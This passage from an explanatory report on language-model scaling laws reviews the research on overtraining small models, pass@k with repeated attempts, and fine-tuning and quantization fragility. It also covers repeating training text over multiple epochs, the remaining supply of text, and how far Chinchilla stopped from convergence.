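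This more extreme recommendation depends heavily on the loss formula. Under the Besiroglu refit, the model with 8.58 billion parameters would need more than 150 trillion tokens to match the larger one. A model below about 7 billion parameters could never match it, because the lowest loss its size allows would still be above the target. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so their data provide little evidence about which version of the formula is right at 1,400 tokens per parameter.

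### Does the loss keep falling?

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Both the loss and the error on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language kept falling over the whole range. However, they trained only the 150-million-parameter model on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, with runs at 5,000 and 10,000. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model only once, on 20 tokens per parameter.

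They read these results as evidence against a proposal by Harm de Vries, who had suggested that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size cannot match the compute-optimal model, however long it trains. None of the models in these runs had reached the point where more text stops helping, but this does not rule out such a limit, because a model's loss can keep falling as it approaches the lowest value the model's size allows.

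Extra text improved the models less than fits to short runs predicted. Sardana and colleagues fitted the loss formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added longer runs in stages and refitted it. The predicted benefit of further training shrank each time. The constant E rose from 0.17 nats in the first fit to 1.45 in the fit to all the runs. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

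Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the loss of overtrained models more successfully in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss above E fell as a power of compute. The exponent was about the same at every ratio, but overtrained models had a higher loss for the same compute. Sardana and colleagues found the same pattern between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter.

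Gadre and colleagues used this regularity to predict the loss of a large run from small ones. They fitted a formula to five models, four trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one, with 11 million parameters, trained on 320. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7% of the measured value. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

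The two studies are compatible because Gadre and colleagues included a long run in their fit and extrapolated to twice its ratio, while Sardana and colleagues extrapolated from ordinary ratios to ones up to a hundred times higher. An error of 0.7% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the loss is E. On a loss of 2.5 nats, it is about 0.02 nats, which is the difference between the 70-billion- and 280-billion-parameter models in the earlier comparison of ways to allocate Chinchilla's compute.

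Predictions of test scores were reliable only for averages. Gadre and colleagues predicted the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3.6%. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their predictions of the average were off by 0.05% to 2.9%, depending on the training text. Their predictions for a single task, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, were off by 26% to 82%. The loss predictions also often failed when a model trained on filtered English text had to predict computer code. A developer can therefore forecast an overtrained model's loss on familiar kinds of text more reliably than how well it will do particular tasks.

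### When a model can try many times

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. Many systems now generate several answers to the same question, which gives small models another advantage, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues worked out how repeated attempts should change pretraining.

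Pass@k measures success as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. The developer has one compute budget for training, which limits 6ND, and another for answering, which limits 2Nk. Choosing the number of parameters N therefore fixes both the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k.

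Roberts and colleagues modelled the result in two ways. In one, they add a term to the usual formula, so that the loss on a task becomes

E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g,

where G and g are further fitted constants. With both budgets fixed, a larger model makes the size term smaller but makes the last two terms larger, since it leaves fewer training tokens and fewer attempts. At the best size these effects cancel:

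a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b + g × G/k^g.

The extra term on the right makes the training term smaller, relative to the size term, than in ordinary compute-optimal training. The best model is therefore smaller and trains for longer.

The other method predicts pass@k directly. Repeated attempts help much more on some questions than on others, so the average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@k. Suppose a model never answers half the questions correctly and answers the other half correctly 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 65% if every question were equally hard, but the true figure is 45%. Roberts and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates vary across questions and how this variation changes as the loss falls.

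Roberts and colleagues fitted both forecasting models to 106 checkpoints (saved versions of a network) with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them, and Roberts and colleagues added 21 that were more heavily overtrained. The tests were four existing sets of language, science and general-knowledge questions and four new sets of 1,000 simple questions each on knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. Under both methods, the best model was far overtrained at every training budget. Roberts and colleagues then extrapolated to 10^25 FLOP of training, allowing as much compute for answering as a 70-billion-parameter model uses in one attempt. In these forecasts, the best models were still much smaller and trained for much longer than under the 20-to-1 rule.

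To test the extrapolation, they refitted both methods to the 85 older checkpoints and predicted the results of the 21 new ones. The loss-based method had an average error of 2.8%, and the accuracy-based method had one of 8.4%. Both somewhat overestimated performance.

They also compared models directly at a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. The answering budget allowed about one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model or 27 by a 37-million-parameter model. The best overtrained model won on all eight tasks. These are four of the results:

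| Task | Best overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Final word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

At this budget, the 37-million-parameter model has about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. The 901-million-parameter model has only about 5, well below the 20-to-1 rule, so some of the comparisons are easier for the overtrained models to win. The LAMBADA result does not have this problem, because the 455-million-parameter model has about 21. On three of the tasks, even the winning models scored below 2%, so those wins are weak evidence of useful ability.

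The advantage also remained after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all the checkpoints on the three tasks that came with training questions, using two standard methods. The best overtrained model still scored higher in all six comparisons. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 66.8% against 57.6% with one method and 56.1% against 29.0% with the other. The recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly but stayed well above the compute-optimal level.

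Every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and larger models may gain less from repeated attempts, or gain on different tasks. Pass@k also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which suits problems where software can check the answers, such as writing a formal proof or a program that has tests. For most other requests, someone has to pick out the right answer, and the benefit of many attempts depends on how well they do it.

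### Fine-tuning and low-precision storage

Overtraining can make a model harder to adapt. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the final version, trained on 3 trillion tokens, was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final version scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard tests, down to the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

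The reversal appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no reversal up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the reversal depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

The OLMo-1B versions came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training separate models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained longer, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower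 rate reduced the damage, but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, a reply from April 2026, attributes more of the fragility to the learning-rate schedule. It measures how much the predictions of saved versions of five language models change when random noise is added to their weights. The models became more sensitive as their learning rates fell. Since developers choose when to lower the rate, the timing suggests that the schedule itself causes the fragility. The final rate alone is unlikely to explain it, because all of Springer and colleagues' small models ended at a rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. If the schedule is the main cause, developers can reduce the problem without cutting the extra training text.

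The same dispute has arisen over storing models at low precision. Developers often round the weights of a finished model from 16 bits to 8 or 4, a step called quantization, to save memory and speed up generation. Sardana and colleagues' dollar estimates assume that 8-bit weights work as well as the originals. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding does more harm to overtrained models. In a study with 465 training runs, the loss added by rounding after training was approximately

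constant × (D^u/N^v) × e^(−P/w),

where P is the number of bits per weight, and u, v and w are positive fitted constants. The values of u and v were similar, so the damage depended mostly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. Past a certain amount of text, further training raised the loss of the rounded model even though it lowered the loss of the original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so that rounding destroys more of it. Their experiments on rounding used models of 30 million to 220 million parameters and up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter.

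*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes how much the amount of training data affects the damage from rounding the weights. In open models, this damage rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, regardless of the amount of training data. The paper attributes most of Kumar and colleagues' result to the learning rates in their experiments. Averaging the weights of several training runs is a partial remedy, since the averaged model lost less from rounding than any of the individual models.

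Developers can also train in low precision, so that the weights adapt to it and the finished model does not need rounding. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model trained on 20 trillion tokens with most of its calculations in a 4-bit format. To measure the effect on training loss, NVIDIA's researchers took copies after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training them in 16 bits. The difference in loss averaged less than 0.4% in each case and did not grow with the amount of earlier training. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, also trained its V4 models with 4-bit weights, but only in the later stages and only for the experts and part of the attention mechanism. These methods make the damage from rounding less of a reason to stop training early, though they do not show what causes it.

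### What developers do

The table shows how far past the compute-optimal point developers train their models. The figures for Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Those for Llama 3 8B come from a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and the figure for Qwen2-0.5B comes from Lee and colleagues. DeepSeek and NVIDIA provide the figures for their own 2026 models. The first three models in the table are dense, and the others are mixture-of-experts models.

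| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
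| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 364 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

Tokens per parameter are easy to confuse with multiples of the compute-optimal ratio. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, about 94 times the 20 tokens per parameter that the compute-optimal rule recommends. Roberts and colleagues describe an older model, Llama 2 7B, as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but it was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times that ratio.

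For mixture-of-experts models, the two ratios measure different things. Tokens per active parameter shows how far the developer has favoured training on more text over using more compute for each token. Tokens per total parameter compares the amount of text with the number of weights available to store what the model learns from it. Total parameters also determine how much memory the model needs.

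DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks almost exactly compute-optimal by total parameters and 34 times past the optimum by active parameters. But the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, so neither comparison is right. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' fit, a model with 32 experts should train on 2.4 to 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, depending on which of two compute budgets is used. Multiplying the dense rule by those factors gives about 50 to 130 tokens per active parameter. This range is a rough guide, since V4-Pro's training took about a thousand times more compute than the larger budget, but V4-Pro's 673 tokens per active parameter is well above it. By this estimate, V4-Pro is overtrained, though much less than a dense model with the same ratio would be.

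Developers often train models of different sizes on nearly the same amount of text. Llama 3 8B and 70B were both trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion. The smaller model in each pair therefore has a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters, even if nobody calculated an optimal ratio for it. Lee and colleagues point out that the supply of useful text limits overtraining. To reach the ratio of Llama 3 8B, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 131 trillion tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

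## Why is most text read only about once, and how often can it be repeated?

A developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the same text again. Most machine learning models are trained on repeated data, as were the first GPT and BERT, but large language models have mostly made a single pass. How much a second or a tenth pass helps now matters in practice because compute for pretraining is growing much faster than the supply of text.

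### Why one pass became normal

Pretraining aims at a low loss on all text of the relevant kind, most of which is not in the training set. Nobody can calculate that loss exactly, or its gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight moves. A batch of text gives an estimate. Let w be the current weights, x a random batch of fresh text, l(w, x) the loss on that batch and L(w) the loss on all text. Then

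average over x of the gradient of l(w, x) = the gradient of L(w).

A single batch can be well off, but the errors average out to zero, so the estimate is unbiased.

A batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on all text only if the weights do not depend on the text in that batch. On a second pass they do, because the first pass adjusted them to fit that text. The batches now estimate the gradient of the loss on the training set, which at first points in nearly the same direction as the gradient on all text. The two directions diverge as the model begins to memorise details specific to the training set, such as the exact wording of one web page.

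During a single pass, the training loss and the loss on unseen text therefore stay close together. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens without repeating any document. At the end, the training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, was 2.60 nats, and the loss on a fixed set of held-out text was 2.58. The held-out loss had fallen from 2.70 after 100 billion tokens to 2.63 after 200 billion and 2.60 after 300 billion.

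A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, because it has already learned part of what the repeated text contains, but training on either takes the same compute per token. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has no reason to repeat text if there is enough new text of equal quality. For years there was enough, even for training runs as large as those of GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

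### Epochs differ between sources

A run of about one epoch can still repeat some of its text. OPEN-1B was trained for 0.89 epochs on each of its four sources (general web pages, educational web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text). But Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates between the two web collections, so the model was probably trained on some pages twice, in slightly different forms.

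Other developers choose the number of epochs for each source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists these numbers for Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters, including a zero for each source the developers considered but left out. The first phase of training used 20 trillion tokens from a mixture of about 23 trillion, or 0.87 of a pass. The second phase used about 6.6 trillion tokens from a higher-quality mixture of 6.3 trillion, or slightly more than one pass. The model can read a source repeatedly even in a phase that covers less than the whole mixture, because the mixture counts a source several times if its planned number of epochs is above one.

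In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe training Loopie, a pair of open mixture-of-experts models. The first stage consisted of four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion training tokens. They repeated the text because they had found in earlier work that several passes over good text could be more effective than one pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. Developers often face this choice, since the remaining fresh text may be worse than the text they have already used.

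### What a repeated token is worth

The usual starting point for estimating the value of repetition is a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of a web corpus, for up to 1,500 epochs. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If a run uses U distinct tokens and makes R further passes after the first, the equivalent number of fresh tokens is

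D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

D' then replaces D in the three-term loss formula. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it at about 15. Each further pass is then worth roughly a fifteenth less than the one before, and adding up these contributions gives approximately the formula above.

The table shows the results for R* = 15, in units of one pass over the same amount of fresh text.

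| Epochs | Total worth in fresh passes | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.89 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.00 | 0 |

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. The effect on the loss is proportionally smaller, because the training term changes slowly with the number of tokens. With the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, having 3.72 times as much fresh text instead of 4 raises the training term by less than 3%. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens and another for one epoch on 178 billion. The model trained on repeated text ended with a loss only 0.5% higher, or about 0.01 nats on a loss of 2.5. The common rule that text can be used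 four times with almost no increase in loss comes from this result.

The formula also implies that training on a fixed corpus, however long it continues, never gives a better result than one pass over 16 times as much fresh text. Under this law, the loss for a model of a given size cannot fall below E + A/N^a + B/(16U)^b.

Muennighoff and colleagues also showed that a single pass uses compute efficiently but leaves much of what the text could teach unlearned. With only 100 million distinct tokens, they got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as in the compute-optimal one-pass run. This took about 7,000 times as much compute and cut the loss by more than half.

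Beyond a certain point, however, the loss in these experiments rose again. In a model trained for 44 epochs, for example, it started to rise partway through the run. The formula cannot describe this, because it assumes that another pass may help very little but never raises the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, would prevent the rise.

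### A small part repeated many times

In the cases so far, every part of the corpus was repeated equally often. Real corpora often contain many copies of a few passages, because developers favour certain sources or fail to remove some duplicates. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, training each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of those tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small subset repeated throughout training.

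The damage was greatest for subsets of intermediate size. Repeating a subset of 100 million tokens 100 times made a model of 800 million parameters do only about as well as one half its size trained on fresh text. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one a very large number of times, did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that an intermediate subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. In support of this, the damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

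Repetition harmed the models' ability to copy text more than the loss indicated. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving the models a paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measuring how well they predicted it. When repeated text made up only 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, models copied as badly as models a third of their size. The same repetition raised the loss on ordinary unseen text by no more than shrinking the model by 15% would have.

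Repeating a small source can still be worthwhile if it is the kind of text the developer cares about. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. A typical run mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with as much fresh English as needed. The best number of repetitions for predicting German grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance for repetition to the regularising effect of the fresh English. Larger models did best with fewer repetitions but still predicted German better than smaller models.

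This is compatible with the damage Hernandez and colleagues found. They repeated their subset far more often, and it was ordinary text, so the model could learn the same skills from the fresh text. Sedova and colleagues measured the loss on German, which the model learned mainly from the repeated text.

Their results also weaken the case for repeating only the best text. In one experiment, they ranked web documents by quality and used different bands of the ranking as the scarce source. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 nats with the top 1% of documents and 2.33 with the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile. The top 1% held only 26 million tokens, so a run that drew even 10% of its 30 billion tokens from it would repeat it about 115 times. Loopie repeats its data far less, with four passes over 570 billion tokens.

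### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replace the shrinking value of repeated tokens with a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1+R))^b + P × R × N/U.

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions R and with the number of parameters per distinct token, where P is a fitted constant. A fuller version adds exponents that make the penalty grow faster than R. Each additional pass then adds a larger penalty than the one before, while its benefit shrinks, so eventually another pass raises the loss.

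Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 epochs. The fuller version accounted for 99% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. It also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own data better, including runs of up to 64 epochs.

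The next table shows the losses that the fuller version predicts, using the fitted constants, for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct training tokens. The losses are in nats and leave out E and the size term, which do not change with the number of epochs.

| Epochs | Too little training | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
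| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Training for about eight epochs (passes through the data) works best, and sixteen epochs are worse than four. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* also has an overfitting term, but that term does not grow with the number of passes. The formula predicts the lowest loss reached at any point in a run, and a developer who keeps the best saved version of the model avoids the later rise in loss.

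Much of the penalty comes from the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues cut P by about 70% by raising the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0. In the example above, this lowers the penalty at 16 epochs from 0.48 to 0.13 nats and raises the best number of epochs to about 13. In single-pass training, the higher weight decay made the loss worse at every compute budget, which helps explain why developers of one-pass models had not adopted it.

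The two laws also give different advice on spending extra compute when text is short. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend adding epochs faster than parameters, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. The latter trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
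| Hoffmann and colleagues, counting repeated text as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants for single-pass training. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these to data from Hoffmann and colleagues rather than to their own single-pass runs, which the constants described poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the Muennighoff formula also favoured larger models. One experiment at a larger scale still favours a smaller model. With 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, Muennighoff and colleagues got a lower loss from a model 27% smaller than the Hoffmann law recommends.

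### How much can unlimited compute extract?

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Their best single models made only 8 to 16 passes over the data, and extra compute was more useful for making models larger than for adding passes. They estimated from four model sizes that the loss would approach 3.43 nats as the model grew without limit.

Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more models of this size were added, the loss was estimated to approach 3.34 nats, or 3.27 after tuning the training for large groups. The best members of a large group were each more overfitted than the best single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained models learn different features of the text, so a group covers more features than any one member.

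Increasing both the size and the number of models gave the lowest limit. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited compute. A single model of 300 million parameters trained to imitate eight such models kept 83% of the improvement, so a developer would not have to run the whole group afterwards.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed that weight decay matters. With 100 million distinct tokens, tuning it together with the other settings lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 nats. This tuning also removed most of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words and had seemed to cope much better with repeated text. Xu and colleagues then gave ordinary models a second training task, predicting the next token with some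 of the earlier ones hidden. This lowered the loss by up to 0.03 nats, about as much as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text would have.

These gains mean that the value of a repeated token depends on how the model is trained. Four or sixteen epochs are limits for a particular training recipe, and the common recipe was developed when repetition was rare.

### Does the four-epoch rule hold for larger models?

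In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the ceiling on repetition is the same for every model and corpus. Qin and colleagues let it vary, using models of 14 to 600 million parameters. In their fit, the counterpart of R* is

R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41),

where K is a constant and D counts only the fresh tokens. Repetition is therefore worth less for larger models and for models with more text per parameter. Qin and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling increased the error on runs left out of the fit by about 40%.

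At 20 tokens per parameter, Qin and colleagues' constants give an R* of about 14 for a model of 30 million parameters, close to Muennighoff and colleagues' value, but only about 4 for one of 600 million. By extrapolation, they recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with roughly compute-optimal amounts of text, and fewer for larger models or corpora. For a model of 70 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens, their formula implies that all passes after the first would together be worth about a fifth of one pass over the same amount of new text. This figure shows only how far the formula departs from the four-epoch rule, because the model is more than a hundred times larger than any in the fit and the exponents are uncertain (the first exponent's 95% interval is −0.71 to −0.15).

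Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, reach the opposite conclusion about the amount of text. They analysed linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, in which they could prove how the error depends on the number of passes. At first, K passes over a dataset are worth almost K times as much fresh data. The benefit levels off at a number of passes that, in the simplest case, grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In their experiments with language models, this saturation point rose from about 4.8 epochs for 500 million tokens to 5.8 for 2 billion. (Qin and colleagues describe this as a result about model size, but N in Yan and colleagues' paper is the number of training examples.)

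The logarithm in the proof depends on the learning rate being constant. Language-model developers normally lower the rate during training, as Qin and colleagues did, and Yan and colleagues note that this may change the relationship. Qin and colleagues infer the value of a repeated token from the gap between a run's loss and a formula fitted to single-pass runs. When a model has a lot of text for its size, the training term is small, so a slight error in that formula can greatly change their estimate.

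Lovelace and colleagues' penalty is partly consistent with both sides. For a given model, it shrinks as the corpus grows, which is what Yan and colleagues would expect. If the model and the corpus both grow tenfold, the penalty gets about three times larger under Lovelace and colleagues' constants for ordinary weight decay, which is closer to Qin and colleagues' result. With strong weight decay, it gets slightly smaller. Regularisation may therefore explain part of the trend with model size, but probably not all of it, because Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay.

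No experiment has yet established how often text can be repeated when training large models. The laws and estimates of Kim, Lovelace, Qin, Sedova, Xu and their colleagues are all based on models of 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in Muennighoff and colleagues' study had 8.7 billion. The four-epoch rule has direct support at that larger size, with about 5 distinct tokens per parameter. Current models are often trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, where Qin and colleagues expect repetition to help least.

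### How much text is left?

Two forecasts of when text will run out cover different stocks of text. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues cited an estimate that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that public text, including lower-quality text and other languages, may run out as early as 2028.

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. If the compute-optimal amount of text grows as the square root of compute, the demand for tokens doubles every year. A developer who had just used all the available text could then cover about two years of growth by training on it for up to four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that repetition could provide the equivalent of at most 16 times the original text, or four years of growth, and approaching that limit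 would take far more than 16 passes. Qin and colleagues' estimates would shorten both periods for large models.

Developers can also add other kinds of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural-language tasks. Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents, for example as questions and answers. About 220 billion of the 1.26 trillion tokens in Loopie's second training stage came from collections of rephrased web text.

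Experiments differ on how much rephrasing helps. Qin and colleagues cite a study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text sped up pretraining five- to tenfold. In their own experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote each document up to 16 times. By their fit, at 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases are worth at most about 35 times the original text for a 30-million-parameter model, well above the limit for plain repetition. For a 600-million-parameter model, the limit is about 0.7 times, compared with 4 for repetition. They expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

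The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Reaching a given loss sooner does not mean that the loss will eventually go lower. The quality of the rewriting model probably matters too, since a paraphrase can add knowledge to the corpus that the rewriting model learned from other text. A small rewriter can add little for a student that is nearly as large, but Loopie's rephrased text came mainly from a 30-billion-parameter model.

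### From the model-size floor to the fixed-corpus floor

The gap between the fixed-corpus floor and the model-size floor depends on how much repeated text helps. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives a rough estimate of the model size at which the corpus becomes the tighter limit. For a single pass over 15 trillion tokens, the training term is about 0.03 nats, which exceeds the size term only for dense models above about 1 trillion parameters. If repetition can make the corpus as useful as one 16 times larger, the training term falls to about 0.01 nats, and the crossover moves to about 20 trillion parameters. Size therefore remains the main limit for a small model trained on most of the web, and a shortage of text matters first for the largest models.

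When text is scarce, developers also lose the reason to stop early, because they have no fresh text on which to train a larger model with the compute they save. A developer with more compute than text would keep training, with strong regularisation, until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. That model could reasonably be called converged, but only to the lowest loss that its corpus and training method allow.

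## How far from perfect prediction is a model when training stops?

In the loss formula, the training term B/D^b is a model's distance above its model-size floor, and the sum of the training and size terms is its distance above the entropy floor. The fitted constants let us calculate both. For Chinchilla, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and the ones that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted both imply that training stopped well short of convergence, but by different amounts.

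### Chinchilla's distance from its floors

The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Losses are in nats.

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above the model-size floor | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| The same distance as a percentage of that floor | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Distance above the entropy floor | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Tokens needed to halve the training term | 16 trillion | 9.3 trillion |
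| Tokens needed to come within 1% of the model-size floor | 2,070 trillion | 60 trillion |

The last row is calculated from the model-size floor, which is 1.899 nats in the refit. The training term has to shrink from 0.075 to 1% of that floor, or 0.019, which is a factor of 3.96. Because the term falls as 1/D^0.3658, the number of tokens has to grow by 3.96^(1/0.3658), or about 43 times. In the published fit, the training term has to shrink by a factor of 8.0 and falls only as 1/D^0.2849, so the number of tokens has to grow about 1,480 times.

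The answers differ by a factor of 34 because the calculation raises a number to the power 1/b, so a small change in the exponent b changes the result a lot. Even rounding b to 0.28, as printed in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, gives a training term of 0.16 nats and changes the last row to about 3,900 trillion tokens.

We can therefore be confident that Chinchilla was far from convergence, but not about how far. Even the smaller estimate of 60 trillion tokens is nearly twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

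The distance from the entropy floor is easier to picture as a probability. By the refit, the probability that Chinchilla gave to the token that came next was typically 85% of what a perfect predictor would have given it, and by the published fit 80%. (These are geometric averages, so the model could be almost perfect on most tokens and very wrong on a few.)

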